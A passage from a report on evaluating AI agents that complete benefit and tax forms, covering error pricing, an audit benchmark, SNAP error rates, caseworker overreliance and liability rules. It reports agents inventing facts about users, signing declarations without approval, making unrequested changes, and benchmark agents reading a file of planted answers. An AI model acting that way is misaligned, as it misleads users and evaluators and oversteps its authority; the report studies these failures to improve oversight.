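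A test of whole-case accuracy would count each of these as one failed case, but the grades depend heavily on when someone finds the error. If a caseworker asked about childcare at the interview, the omission would cost the mother nothing. If someone found it after a month, it would have cost her 3% of a month's wages, which is level 2. After a year, it would have cost her $600, or 37% of a month's wages, which is level 3. Testers should therefore publish their assumptions about when errors are found along with the grades.

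Failing to report the hours would become a level 4 error if the agency accused her of hiding them. Through its MiDAS system, Michigan accused thousands of people of fraud when their overpayments were honest mistakes.

### The type of an error and its severity

Developers often classify an agent's errors by what the agent did. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven types of error for agents that carry out tasks on websites. Two, unclear requests and faulty use of software tools, mainly help developers find the cause of a failure. The other five apply directly to official forms, and errors of each type can be trivial or severe.

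| Type | A case with little harm | A case with severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, such as entering a wrong value | Tax that is $3 too low | The wrong category of residence permit |
| Hallucination, such as inventing facts about the user | An invented answer to an optional survey question | An invented statement that nobody else in the home has income |
| Execution, such as stopping too early | Not saving a copy of the form | Missing the deadline for an appeal |
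| Critical point, such as going ahead without permission | Submitting a correct form just before the user would have approved it | Signing a false declaration |
| Side effect, meaning a lasting change that nobody requested | Signing the user up for a newsletter | Switching to paperless notices, so that a renewal letter goes unread |

The most common type of error does not necessarily do the most harm. On one set of web tasks, Rosset and colleagues counted about 1.05 execution errors per attempt by GPT-5, but only 0.02 side effects. If an execution error cost $5 on average and a side effect cost $500, the side effects would do almost twice as much damage ($10 per attempt, compared with about $5.30). A developer who fixed the most frequent types first would get to side effects near the end.

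Error types are still useful because they suggest a remedy. An agent that invents facts needs different training from one that stops too early. But testers have to grade harm separately from type, based on the circumstances of each error.

The researchers also score process and outcome separately. An agent that does everything right until a login page stops it, and clearly reports this, gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. The outcome is what counts for a claimant, because she has no claim on file. But the clear report reduces her expected loss, since she can apply by post before a deadline passes.

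Their scoring system, which uses a language model, distinguishes minor from serious faults to some extent. It takes no marks off for small ones, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, and takes more off for worse side effects. It judges the outcome by whether a reasonable user would regard the task as done. This works for shopping, where buyers can see whether they got the right product. But the mother would regard her application as done even with the childcare costs missing, so a benefits test needs an expert's judgement instead of the user's.

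### Pricing errors in Brazilian company filings

Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) point out in *Priced, not passed* that mainstream tests of agents don't price errors in money. Their own test, malha, prices errors this way, but it concerns companies rather than citizens. A program generates a fictional Brazilian company's records for a full year, including invoices, accounts and tax filings, and plants defects in them. The agent audits these existing records and reports the defects it finds.

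The loss is the cost of every defect the agent misses plus R$250 for every false alarm, which represents the professional time spent checking it:

L = Σ E(d) + 250 × n

Here E(d) is the expected cost of a missed defect d, the sum covers all missed defects, and n is the number of false alarms. E(d) is based on the fines in a 1991 Brazilian law. The table applies the formula to an invented company with annual revenue of R$2 million and a defect in a R$40,000 transaction. The letter p stands for the chance that the tax authority finds the defect and demands payment.

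| Kind of defect | Expected cost if missed | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty presentation, such as accounts that don't balance | 0.5% of annual revenue | R$10,000 |
| Faulty transaction record, such as a duplicate entry | 5% of the transaction, up to 1% of annual revenue | R$2,000 |
| Wrong treatment, such as a personal expense booked as a business cost | p × 1.75 × the value | R$3,500, R$10,500 or R$28,000 |

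The three amounts in the last row are for p = 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40. These probabilities are the researchers' assumptions, not measured audit rates. The factor of 1.75 is the amount due plus a 75% fine. Some defects, such as an invoice missing from the accounts, incur both of the last two costs.

In this example, accounts that don't balance cost more than a wrongly booked expense at the lowest probability, but much less at the highest. The ranking of audit methods changes for the same reason. In the first study, the researchers compared two agents with a simple rules engine, using 30 invented companies. The table shows how far each agent's average loss per audit was above or below the engine's.

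| Chance of enforcement | Agent using a Gemini model | Agent using a DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | R$5,087 higher | R$5,417 higher |
| 15% | R$2,682 higher | R$4,439 higher |
| 40% | R$3,329 lower | R$1,993 higher |

The engine had no rules for wrong treatment, so it missed all of those defects, but it caught the other kinds in 28 of the 30 companies. The Gemini agent found about 58% of both. As enforcement becomes more likely, wrongly treated items cost more, so the engine's failure to find them matters more. The Gemini agent's lead at a 40% probability of enforcement and its deficit at 15% could both be due to chance.

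This study has a serious flaw because the agents could open a file that listed the kinds of defect planted in each company. They did so in most of the runs the researchers checked, so the results may make the agents look better than they were.

In the second study, the researchers gave the engine text read from scanned documents and four extra rules. With clean scans, its average loss was R$108 per company, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent. With badly degraded scans, the losses were R$4,937 and R$5,986, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had written the extra rules after seeing failures on the same companies, so the engine had an advantage in this comparison.

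In the third study, with 60 new companies, whether adding an agent to the improved engine saved money depended on the cost of a false alarm. The combination found nine more defects than the engine alone but raised 123 more false alarms. It was cheaper for nine companies, more expensive for 45 and equal for six. Its average loss was still R$679 lower, because a few of the additional defects were very expensive. That advantage disappears if a false alarm costs more than about R$581. The agent was instructed that rejected findings cost nothing, which may have encouraged it to report too many.

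The engine did better still when a model only transcribed the scanned pages and the rules were used for the auditing. This setup cost less than the engine with the agent for 54 companies and did not cost more for any company.

Theodoro and Theodoro conclude that their agents did not beat strong rules engines, but they do not claim that agents never could. In the third study, a program meant to confirm all 123 planted defects confirmed only 121. Under rules the researchers had set in advance, this failed check made all the study's results exploratory. The companies were synthetic, and the engine's rules shared a list of keywords with the program that planted the defects, which gave the engine an advantage it would not have with real accounts. The last two studies used inexpensive models, and none of the three included a human accountant. Both researchers list the software firm Avenza Cloud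 as their affiliation.

A citizen's agent faces a similar choice each time it decides whether to ask a question, but the stakes are very different. Suppose one applicant in 50 has childcare costs that she would not mention unless asked, and leaving them out costs her $600. Asking takes a few seconds and saves an average of $12 per applicant. The agent should ask, even though 49 of the 50 answers will change nothing. But it cannot ask about everything, because applicants may give up on a form with hundreds of questions.

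### What SNAP's official error rate counts

American officials already measure SNAP errors in dollars. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and work out what each should have received (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, divided by the benefits paid.

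The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they do not cancel out. If a state pays one household $260 and another $140 when each should get $200, it has spent the right amount in total, but its error rate is 30% ($120 out of $400). The rate therefore captures harm in both directions, but it gives both the same weight, although $60 too little may mean less food this month and $60 too much may mean a debt next year.

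The national rate for the 2025 fiscal year was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to USDA (2026). States with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027. The federal government has paid these costs in full until now.

The rate leaves out several kinds of harm. Auditors ignore differences below a threshold, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024. The mother's loss of $50 a month would count as zero, although it comes to $600 a year. The sample also includes only households that receive benefits, so it misses people who never apply. Wrongly refusing a household that should get $300 a month adds nothing to a state's error rate, and a state under pressure could reduce its rate by refusing doubtful claims.

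USDA measures a separate error rate for denied, terminated and suspended benefits, which was 44.5% nationally in fiscal year 2023. The rate also counts faulty procedures, unclear notices and late action, so the share of these households that should have received benefits may be lower. In 2024 the rate was 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* table. It measures cases, not dollars, and the new charges to states do not depend on it.

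The payment error rate does not measure fraud either, as USDA (2025) notes. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, attributes it to unintentional mistakes by state agencies. But the auditors' data also include errors caused by a household not reporting something, and an omission by a claimant's agent could be counted among them.

Auditors are unlikely to find any particular omission. According to FOX 5 NY's *USDA* report, states review a total of about 50,000 cases a year, out of millions of households. When a state finds an error, it has to repay the household for an underpayment or recover an overpayment. The reviews measure how common errors are, but they protect very few claimants.

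### AI that checks claims before payment

States can also reduce error rates by checking claims before they pay. Chohlas-Wood used the official audit data to simulate three ways of choosing what to check. A statistical model can rank cases by risk of error, AI can flag specific discrepancies in the files, or staff can use both. With both, staff check the flags in order of risk and then search the riskiest unflagged cases.

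Of 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below that level, the risk model alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the risk model and the combined method succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much staff time.

The study is a simulation in which no AI system read a case file. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags are right, and that a reviewer needs five minutes per flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. An ordinary check of one part of a case is assumed to take ten minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. Staff would then spend about eight minutes on flags for each error they correct (5 ÷ 0.64). If one ordinary check in five covers a part with an error, they would spend 100 minutes per correction (10 ÷ 0.10). Much of the AI's advantage comes from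 the assumptions, as Chohlas-Wood acknowledges.

The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when the assumptions changed, but AI flags alone succeeded in between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which errors AI could detect. Starting rates in the public data are also lower than the official rates, which makes the 6% target easier to reach.

The simulation assumes that AI generally cannot detect information the applicant never reported, such as the mother's childcare costs. If agencies adopted AI checking tools, they might catch many of the wrong entries made by a citizen's agent but few of its omissions. Testers should then give omissions a higher expected loss, because they would be more likely than other errors to go uncaught.

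The study measures payment errors and the cost of reviews, not wrongful refusals or delays. If a correct payment is flagged by mistake, the review could delay it while the agency asks for another document. The family would go without the money in the meantime, but the state's error rate would not show the delay.

### Harm that has no price

One objection to all these methods is that money cannot measure hunger or the loss of legal status. A benefit that arrives six weeks late with full back pay counts as no financial loss to the family, even if the children missed meals. Someone who loses a residence permit may also lose a job, a home and the right to live with their family.

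Adding up gains and losses in money can also make a bad trade look acceptable. Suppose an agent's error makes one person lose a permit, which testers value at $50,000, while the agent saves 10,000 other people $5 each. The total is zero, so the agent appears harmless. But the person who lost the permit gets none of the savings and did not agree to the trade.

Refusing to price errors does not solve this problem, because a pass rate gives every error the same weight and so treats the lost permit and the $3 tax error as equally bad. The prices in malha can at least be challenged, since anyone who thinks R$250 is too low for a false alarm can change it and see which method then performs best.

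Testers can measure mainly financial losses in money and count severe errors separately. On the illustrative scale, an error that does lasting harm is level 4 whatever the sum involved, so even a late payment is level 4 if it leaves children without food. A developer could then have to keep the expected loss from level 1 to 3 errors low and also stay within a strict limit on level 4 errors, which savings elsewhere could not offset. People who have lived on benefits or gone through the immigration system should help set the grades, since they know consequences that an accountant or software engineer might overlook. They should do this before the test so that nobody can adjust the grades to suit the results.

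A strict limit on severe errors takes many test cases to verify because such errors should be rare. If an agent handles 100 residence permit cases without a severe error, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 cases with no severe errors.

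## Does human review catch an agent's mistakes?

Developers usually count on the applicant, a caseworker or an adviser to catch an agent's mistakes when they read and approve the form, before it goes to the agency. If the mother's agent has left out her childcare costs, this review may be the last chance to save her $600. Researchers have rarely measured how many mistakes such reviewers catch, and the best evidence from benefits work is about advice rather than forms.

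### 125 caseworkers and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how a chatbot's mistakes affect the people who use it. They recruited 125 caseworkers, with an average of four years' experience, from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes, but they don't decide claims.

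Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that agency staff often make, according to the audits behind SNAP's official error rate. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which is allowed only if the client is 60 or over or has a disability. At least two experts checked each answer.

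A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a suggestion that appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. Language models had generated the suggestions beforehand. For each question, the researchers and SNAP experts had picked the most helpful correct suggestion and, where they could, the most plausible incorrect one. The researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100% by choosing which version to show.

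The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was 53% to 73% accurate got 57% right, those with one that was 80% to 93% accurate got 73%, and those with one that was 96% to 100% accurate got 76%. The most accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, only 3 points more than the chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate.

The researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion for 35 questions. The table shows how often caseworkers answered these correctly.

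| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Most caseworkers could answer the easy questions on their own, but a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. The true fall may be somewhat smaller. There were only four easy questions, and the researchers classed them as easy because the control group had done well on them, which could partly have been luck.

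The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it really was. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it. More experienced caseworkers did little better. The suggestions didn't save time either. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without one.

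### What approval adds and what it can spoil

Many proposals for safe AI require a human to approve what the system produces. The experiment suggests two reasons why this can fail.

When a reviewer approves wrong advice, an agency or developer that sees the approval may do less checking of its own. As the easy questions showed, a reviewer's ability to answer a question unaided is a poor guide to how well she will review an agent's answer. Testing caseworkers on the rules before putting them in charge of an agent would therefore not reveal whether they will accept its wrong advice.

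Reviewers can also introduce errors by rejecting correct advice. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every AI suggestion was right. They call this levelling-off in accuracy the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

A rough calculation shows the combined effect of the two failures. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions like the 35 in the table and gets 90 right. At the rates in the bottom row, caseworkers would correct about two of its ten mistakes but end up with a wrong answer on about 24 of the 90 questions it got right, for a final score of about 68 out of 100. On questions like these, review would improve the results only if the assistant was right less than about 41% of the time.

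This is a reason to doubt caseworkers' approval of answers about difficult rules, but a weaker reason to doubt a person's review of a form. Reviewing a form partly means recognising facts, and evidence from medicine suggests that people can be much better at this. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor knows what happened at an appointment they attended, much as the mother knows what she earns.

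The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives a small example of both points. An audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors worked from the draft containing the invention. Five removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. When the doctors wrote their own notes on the cases with omissions, they left out the same item 58% of the time. The researchers took this to mean that the items were not critical. It also shows that a reviewer may not notice an omission if she would have left out the same thing herself.

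Warning caseworkers that the chatbot makes mistakes might stop them from following bad advice, but it could also put them off good advice. Earlier research found that citations make people trust an answer more, which helps only if the answer is right or the reader checks the source. Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether citations also make caseworkers more accurate. They suggest that caseworkers should perhaps not use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility.

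The experiment differed from real casework in several ways. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, although in practice they could consult a manual or a colleague. Participants said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The multiple-choice format may overstate chatbots' accuracy, because an existing chatbot scored 85% on a set of these questions but 76% when it had to answer in its own words. Almost 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in because real caseworkers get distracted too, and the results were similar without them.

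Most importantly for an agent that works for a citizen, the reviewers were trained staff. Ordinary applicants would probably know fewer of the rules and be even less able to reject bad advice about them. They would know far more about their own households, but the questions did not test that knowledge.

The chatbot in that comparison came from Nava, a US company that builds technology for public services. One of the researchers works there, and a third of the participants had taken part in its chatbot pilot. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues summarise the experiment for Nava as a 40% average improvement in accuracy. This must be a relative increase, about 20 percentage points on the control group's 49%. Their summary does not mention the harm done by wrong suggestions.

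### A form-filling assistant in Riverside County

Nava has also built an agent that fills in benefit applications for caseworkers. It developed the tool with the nonprofit Amplifi and staff at the Riverside County Children and Families Commission in California, using a $1.5 million grant from Google. The caseworker sits with a client while the agent copies information from the county's records into the application. The agent is not allowed to decide whether the client is eligible, and only the caseworker can submit the form.

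Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* describes how the caseworker keeps an eye on it:

| Stage | What the caseworker sees or does |
|---|---|
| Before filling in the form | Answers a list of questions about missing information |
| During the work | Confirms key facts that the agent should not assume, such as income |
| At any time | Presses "Stop" to pause the agent, or "Take control" to use its browser herself |
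| Before submission | Reviews a summary in which labels show where the entries came from |

The labels show which entries the agent copied from a record and which it inferred, and explain each inference. This helps because a wrong inference can look sensible. In Nava's *How to scope and define human-centered agentic AI tools*, the agent answered "No" to a question about homelessness because the client had a mailing address. Caseworkers objected, since someone without a home can still have a mailing address.

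Propel's two consumer agents made up statements about a Social Security number instead of asking for it. Nava's design addresses this fault because the agent should stop and ask when the number is missing. The source labels offer less protection against a wage in the county's records that was correct last year but is now out of date, because its source will look reliable. They can't help with an empty childcare box unless the agent also marks what it left blank. The questions at the start are a better safeguard against that omission, if one of them is about childcare.

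Nava found that making the agent ask for approval at every step can lead to "rubber stamping", in which a tired caseworker accepts everything by default. Suppose a form has 50 entries and one is wrong. If the agent asks about all 50, a caseworker who clicks "yes" every time without reading is right 98% of the time, and careful reading will seem pointless long before she reaches the mistake. If the agent asks about only five doubtful entries and the wrong one is among them, one question in five concerns a real mistake. But if the mistake is among the other 45, the agent never asks her about it. A developer therefore has to know which entries tend to be wrong, and which would do serious harm if wrong, before deciding what the agent should ask about.

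Too much information can also distract a reviewer. An early version displayed the agent's full commentary on its own work, which confused caseworkers more than it reassured them. The current version keeps a list of actions that caseworkers can open.

According to Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant*, 20 staff members were to test the tool from February to June 2026. Nava says they used it with real families, and Nava presented what it had learned at an online event on 27 August. It does not appear to have published how many mistakes the agent made or how many the caseworkers caught. Such figures may exist, because the project's evaluation covers several subjects, including accuracy and appropriate oversight, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications*.

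Most of the public information about the tool is opinion from staff and from Nava, which built it. In Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026), a caseworker said that the tool left more time for conversation with clients and that improvements to it had made staff more confident in using it. That confidence is a benefit if it is warranted, but in the Los Angeles experiment, confidence in the chatbot was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

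Nava also counts how often caseworkers press "Stop" or "Take control" and treats the counts as signs of trust and accuracy. A low count is hard to interpret because caseworkers may have had nothing to correct or may have stopped watching.

### Whether public bodies can keep up

A caseworker can review an agent properly only if her employer gives her the time and training. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether public bodies are set up for such review. The researchers interviewed six officials from six German agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. The interviews concerned digital projects inside the agencies, not agents that work for citizens.

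In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility reviewed a project at certain points, such as when it used a new kind of data or moved from prototype to wider use. They could veto the project, but they generally stopped monitoring it once they had approved it. Project teams often saw these units as opponents, and some scaled back their plans before showing them to the reviewers.

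Approval of this kind suits software that stays the same. An agent can behave differently from one case to the next, and its developer can update the model without notice. Neither would necessarily trigger a new review. Having to examine every unusual action by an agent would soon overwhelm the specialist units. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents.

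Staff in those departments are poorly placed to take on checking an agent's work. The officials said that digital skills outside the specialist units were generally low and workloads were often very high, so staff saw supervising imperfect tools as one more burden. Even at five minutes each, checking 1,000 applications a week would take an office about 83 hours, or the time of two full-time employees.

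Checking can also use up the time an AI tool was meant to save. In the Colorado trial of AI-drafted questions for unemployment claims, only half of the officials believed the tool saved them time. Magesh and colleagues report that on complicated cases, editing took up the time saved by the faster first draft.

Six interviews in one country can identify problems but can't show how common they are. All the officials had also taken a course on AI in the public sector, so their agencies may be better prepared than most. Some described arrangements that worked better, such as steering groups in which the reviewers helped to manage the project from the start. Even so, moving oversight to front-line staff gives the job to people much like the caseworkers in Los Angeles, who had trouble recognising wrong advice. Schmitz and colleagues also expect that the technology may influence its supervisors'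 judgement, so they want to keep some central oversight.

An agency has even less control over an agent that an applicant brings. It didn't choose the agent and may not know about it, so its own approval process never begins. The applicant may then be the only person who reviews the form before she signs it.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

Testers can plant errors in completed forms to see whether reviewers catch them, just as they can plant errors in pre-filled tax returns to test agents. The Los Angeles experiment used wrong suggestions in much the same way, but they were answers to questions, and all of them counted equally. Testers of a citizen's agent should grade each planted error by severity beforehand and include ordinary applicants among the reviewers.

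Catching the planted errors should require different kinds of knowledge, because applicants and caseworkers are likely to miss different things. The last column below is a prediction for the test to check.

| Planted error | What a reviewer must know to spot it | Who is likelier to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wages from before the mother's hours fell | What she earns now | The applicant |
| A deduction for medical travel that she is too young to claim | The rule | The caseworker |
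| An empty box for childcare costs | That she pays a neighbour, and that the cost counts | Neither, unless they talk |
| Paperless notices that she did not request | That she rarely opens her online account, and what she could miss | The applicant, if she understands the term |

Applicants who take part in a test should review forms about their own lives. If they have to memorise an invented household, they may miss a wrong wage because they forgot the correct one. Testers could ask them about their real circumstances and have software fill in a form from the answers, with mistakes planted in some entries. The form would stay in a test environment, and the testers would delete the data afterwards. They would also have to tell each participant what they had changed, so that nobody leaves believing a false rule.

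Most of the forms should contain no planted error. Reviewers who find a mistake in every form will start looking for mistakes, which they wouldn't do at home with an agent that is usually right. The testers can say that some forms may contain mistakes without saying how many. They should also repeat the test after a few months of use. Caseworkers used Nava's chatbot less as its 14-week pilot went on, and they could also become less careful about checking an agent.

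The test should record both how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct entries they change by mistake. Testers need to score a control group working without the agent and the agent's unreviewed forms, to see whether the agent and reviewer together do better than either alone.

Testers could use the same method to compare form designs, randomly assigning reviewers to a plain form, a form with source labels, or a form that asks them to confirm every entry. If Nava is right about rubber stamping, reviewers who must confirm every entry will catch no more errors than those who see source labels.

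Testers can then use the catch rate for each kind of error to calculate the expected loss. The table shows invented results for 1,000 applications.

| Error | Number | Cost of each | Share that applicants catch | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong wage | 40 | $200 | 70% | $2,400 |
| Missing childcare costs | 20 | $600 | 10% | $10,800 |

The applicants catch 30 of the 60 errors but prevent only about a third of the loss, which falls from $20,000 to $13,200. Measuring these percentages reliably would take a large test. With 300 planted errors and a catch rate of 60%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about five or six percentage points either way. For a severity grade with only 50 errors, it could move the rate by about 14 points.

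A developer could also use results like these to decide what to fix. If a better review screen helped applicants catch every wrong wage, $10,800 of the loss would remain. If the agent instead asked everyone about childcare before filling in the form, and this prevented 18 of the 20 omissions, the total remaining loss would fall to about $3,500, even if applicants reviewed the form no better than before.

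## Who answers for an agent that acts for a citizen, and how should it be supervised?

Some mistakes will get past both the agent and the applicant who checks its work. Legislators wrote the rules on who bears the resulting loss with human helpers in mind, and nobody has yet settled how they apply to software.

### Three roles for human helpers

Propel sorts the people who help Americans deal with public programmes into three roles, with increasing powers.

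| Role | Examples | What the helper does | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assister | SNAP outreach workers, volunteer tax helpers | Explains the programme, gathers documents, prepares the form | The applicant |
| Preparer | Tax return preparers, health insurance brokers | Prepares a filing and answers for it | The preparer, although a taxpayer still owes any unpaid tax |
| Representative | A relative whom a SNAP household names in writing | Acts in the applicant's place | Mostly the household, in the case of SNAP |

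An authorised representative, a person with the legal power to act for an applicant, can do almost everything the applicant can. According to Connecticut's *Authorized Representatives (A-Rep) and Authorized Shoppers*, a representative can apply for SNAP, complete the interview, supply proof and, in most cases, collect and spend the benefits.

Propel writes that representatives absorb the legal risk of acting for someone else, but SNAP's rules put much of that risk on the household. The federal regulation on the government's eCFR website requires the state to warn a household that it will be liable for any overpayment caused by wrong information from its representative. Treatment centres and group homes that act for their residents are an exception. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also makes a representative who causes an overpayment responsible for repaying it, alongside every adult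 in the household.

Suppose the mother's sister was her representative and failed to report that the mother's hours had gone back up. The mother would owe the $1,200 overpayment, but the state could also pursue the sister. If an AI agent made the same mistake, the state would have no obvious person to pursue except the mother.

An agent could not serve as a household's representative under the current rules, which require an adult who knows enough about the household's circumstances. A state can bar a representative for up to a year for knowingly giving false information. To prevent abuse, it can also limit how many households one person represents. A limit that suits a neighbour or a charity worker would make little sense for software with a million users.

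### Should agents only assist?

Propel argues that AI agents should be assisters because they cannot incur liability under current US law. It proposes four principles for them:

- Agents should identify themselves and not impersonate the user, and governments should track how AI-assisted cases turn out. California's BenefitsCal website can already mark such cases, and elsewhere an agent could upload a cover page.
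- Agents should not sign anything or accept legal terms unless the user also sees the complete text.
- Users should always be able to reach their own accounts, and to revoke an agent's access without losing control of their case.
- Users should have the chance to review any information that may affect their eligibility or the amount they get.

Both agents that Propel tested broke the rule about legal terms by ticking the declaration. The rule on review has a gap, because some choices that don't affect eligibility, such as switching to paperless notices, can still do serious harm.

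Propel's argument from liability also leaves out the company that runs the agent, which can pay compensation even though its software can't. If an agent left out childcare costs in 20 of every 1,000 applications, at a cost of $600 each, 100,000 applications would cost families $1.2 million. A company with an assister's legal position would owe them nothing. If it had to pay, it would have a strong reason to make its agent ask everyone about childcare. But liability would have this effect only for losses that someone discovers, and families seldom discover underclaims.

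There is also a case for giving agents more authority. The people who most need a representative are often the least able to check a form. Someone who spends a month in hospital can't review a renewal, and an agent limited to assisting can only send reminders. Propel reports that 17 million people lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for procedural reasons when pandemic protections ended. An agent with standing permission to submit a payslip might have prevented some of those losses.

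Requiring an applicant to sign off on an agent's work doesn't guarantee a useful check. Caseworkers with years of experience often accepted a chatbot's wrong answers about SNAP rules, so an applicant's approval may do more to make her responsible for a mistake than to prevent it.

One compromise would be to make an agent's authority depend on the action. The agent could have standing permission for steps that are easy to reverse, such as booking an interview or sending a document the applicant has already approved. It would need the applicant's consent each time for steps where an error could be serious, such as declaring who lives in her home or withdrawing an appeal. An applicant who couldn't give that consent would still need a human representative.

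### When TurboTax sent in SNAP applications

In early 2015, Intuit added a tool called Benefit Assist to its tax software, TurboTax. It used people's tax information to check whether they might qualify for SNAP and offered to apply on their behalf. Intuit filled in each state's paper form and faxed it to the authorities.

In *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015), the Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that runs SNAP, said it had no legal power to make Intuit, a private company, change or halt its Benefit Assist tool. The agency had learned about the tool from states that were already receiving the applications. Some states questioned whether forms without the instructions page or the voter registration form were valid. The agency told them to process every application that had a name, an address and a signature, which the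 applicant could draw with a mouse or a finger.

Propel tells the story as a warning, but government documents don't fully support its account. Propel says that Intuit named itself as the authorised representative. The federal memo describes applicants signing for themselves and does not mention a representative, although an applicant could have signed and also named one. Propel also says that states received forms containing only special characters. The memo only told states what to do if they received such forms, so it doesn't confirm how common they were.

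The tool also came back sooner than Propel's account suggests. Intuit stopped submitting applications on 30 January. *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), from North Carolina's Department of Health and Human Services, reports that Intuit agreed on 2 February to suspend the service until the state had reviewed a new version. By 6 February, the tool was running again without the state's knowledge, this time with a link to the state's benefits website.

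The department also found that the tool's benefit estimates appeared to be wrong. Some families already receiving SNAP trusted the estimate over their caseworker's figure and thought they were reapplying to get that amount. The state had to prepare a notice for its website telling them not to apply again.

North Carolina's counties received more than 12,000 faxed applications in 2015, according to North Carolina DHHS's *Social Services Monthly Updates* (2016). In a letter that February, the state asked counties for details so that it could measure the extra cost (North Carolina DHHS, 2015). At an hour each, 12,000 applications would take one full-time employee about six years. The state's letters don't record how many applicants qualified. If many did, the faxes brought families food assistance they might otherwise have missed.

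Intuit asked North Carolina in 2016 whether it could resume the faxes, and the state refused. The company discontinued the tool that May. In October, it released the software's code through the federal health department for anyone to use.

An earlier project with another tax company began with more coordination. The California Department of Social Services told every county welfare director in advance that H&R Block's offices would hand out food stamp applications and brief instructions (*H&R Block Food Stamp Outreach Project*, 2005). This service was far simpler, since customers still had to file their own applications.

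### Australia, Estonia and the EU

Australian officials expect citizens to use AI agents to deal with government, but are not ready for them. At a conference in September 2026, the tax office's chief information officer, Mark Sawade, described a future in which people ask a personal agent to fill out their tax return and that agent deals with the government's own agents. Services Australia's deputy chief executive, Jonathon Thorpe, said that agencies could not yet establish the identity of a citizen's agent. Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026) reports that he also asked what the government's responsibility would be if someone set up an agent without adequate limits.

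The Australian Government's technical standard requires agencies to give each of their AI agents a unique identity and access only to the information and tools it needs. Agencies must also plan kill switches and make sure that auditors can examine the fail-safes. The standard does not apply to a taxpayer's agent, so in the conversation that Sawade imagines, the taxpayer's agent might lack the controls that the government's agent would have.

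Australian tax law has a useful way of dividing responsibility between a taxpayer and a human helper. A taxpayer who gives a registered tax agent all the relevant facts can generally avoid a penalty if the agent carelessly makes a false statement, though she still owes the tax. A taxpayer who used a consumer AI agent would not have this protection unless a registered tax agent was responsible for its work.

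Estonia plans to adapt its existing system of digital mandates, which are official records that one party may act for another. In June 2026, the prime minister announced plans to give AI agents their own digital identities. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that the plan would extend Estonia's existing systems for identity and delegated authority to agents that act for a user, but would not make those agents legal persons. Some headlines had described the plan as legal rights for bots. Ilves presents this explanation as a personal view, not government policy.

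A mandate would settle Thorpe's question about identity, because the agency could see whom the agent represents. It would leave the question about liability open, because an agent with a valid mandate to claim a benefit could still enter the wrong income.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates the agency's use of AI rather than the citizen's. It classes an AI system as high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses it to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. The authority must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell claimants that it uses the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

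An agent that works only for the applicant falls outside this category, because the authority doesn't use it. The high-risk rules could apply, however, if a public body offered applicants an agent that also assessed their eligibility. The Act's duties on users don't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Developers must still, among other things, normally make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, which could apply if an agent phoned a caseworker. The Act does not determine whether an agent may sign a benefits form, or who pays if it fills one in wrongly.

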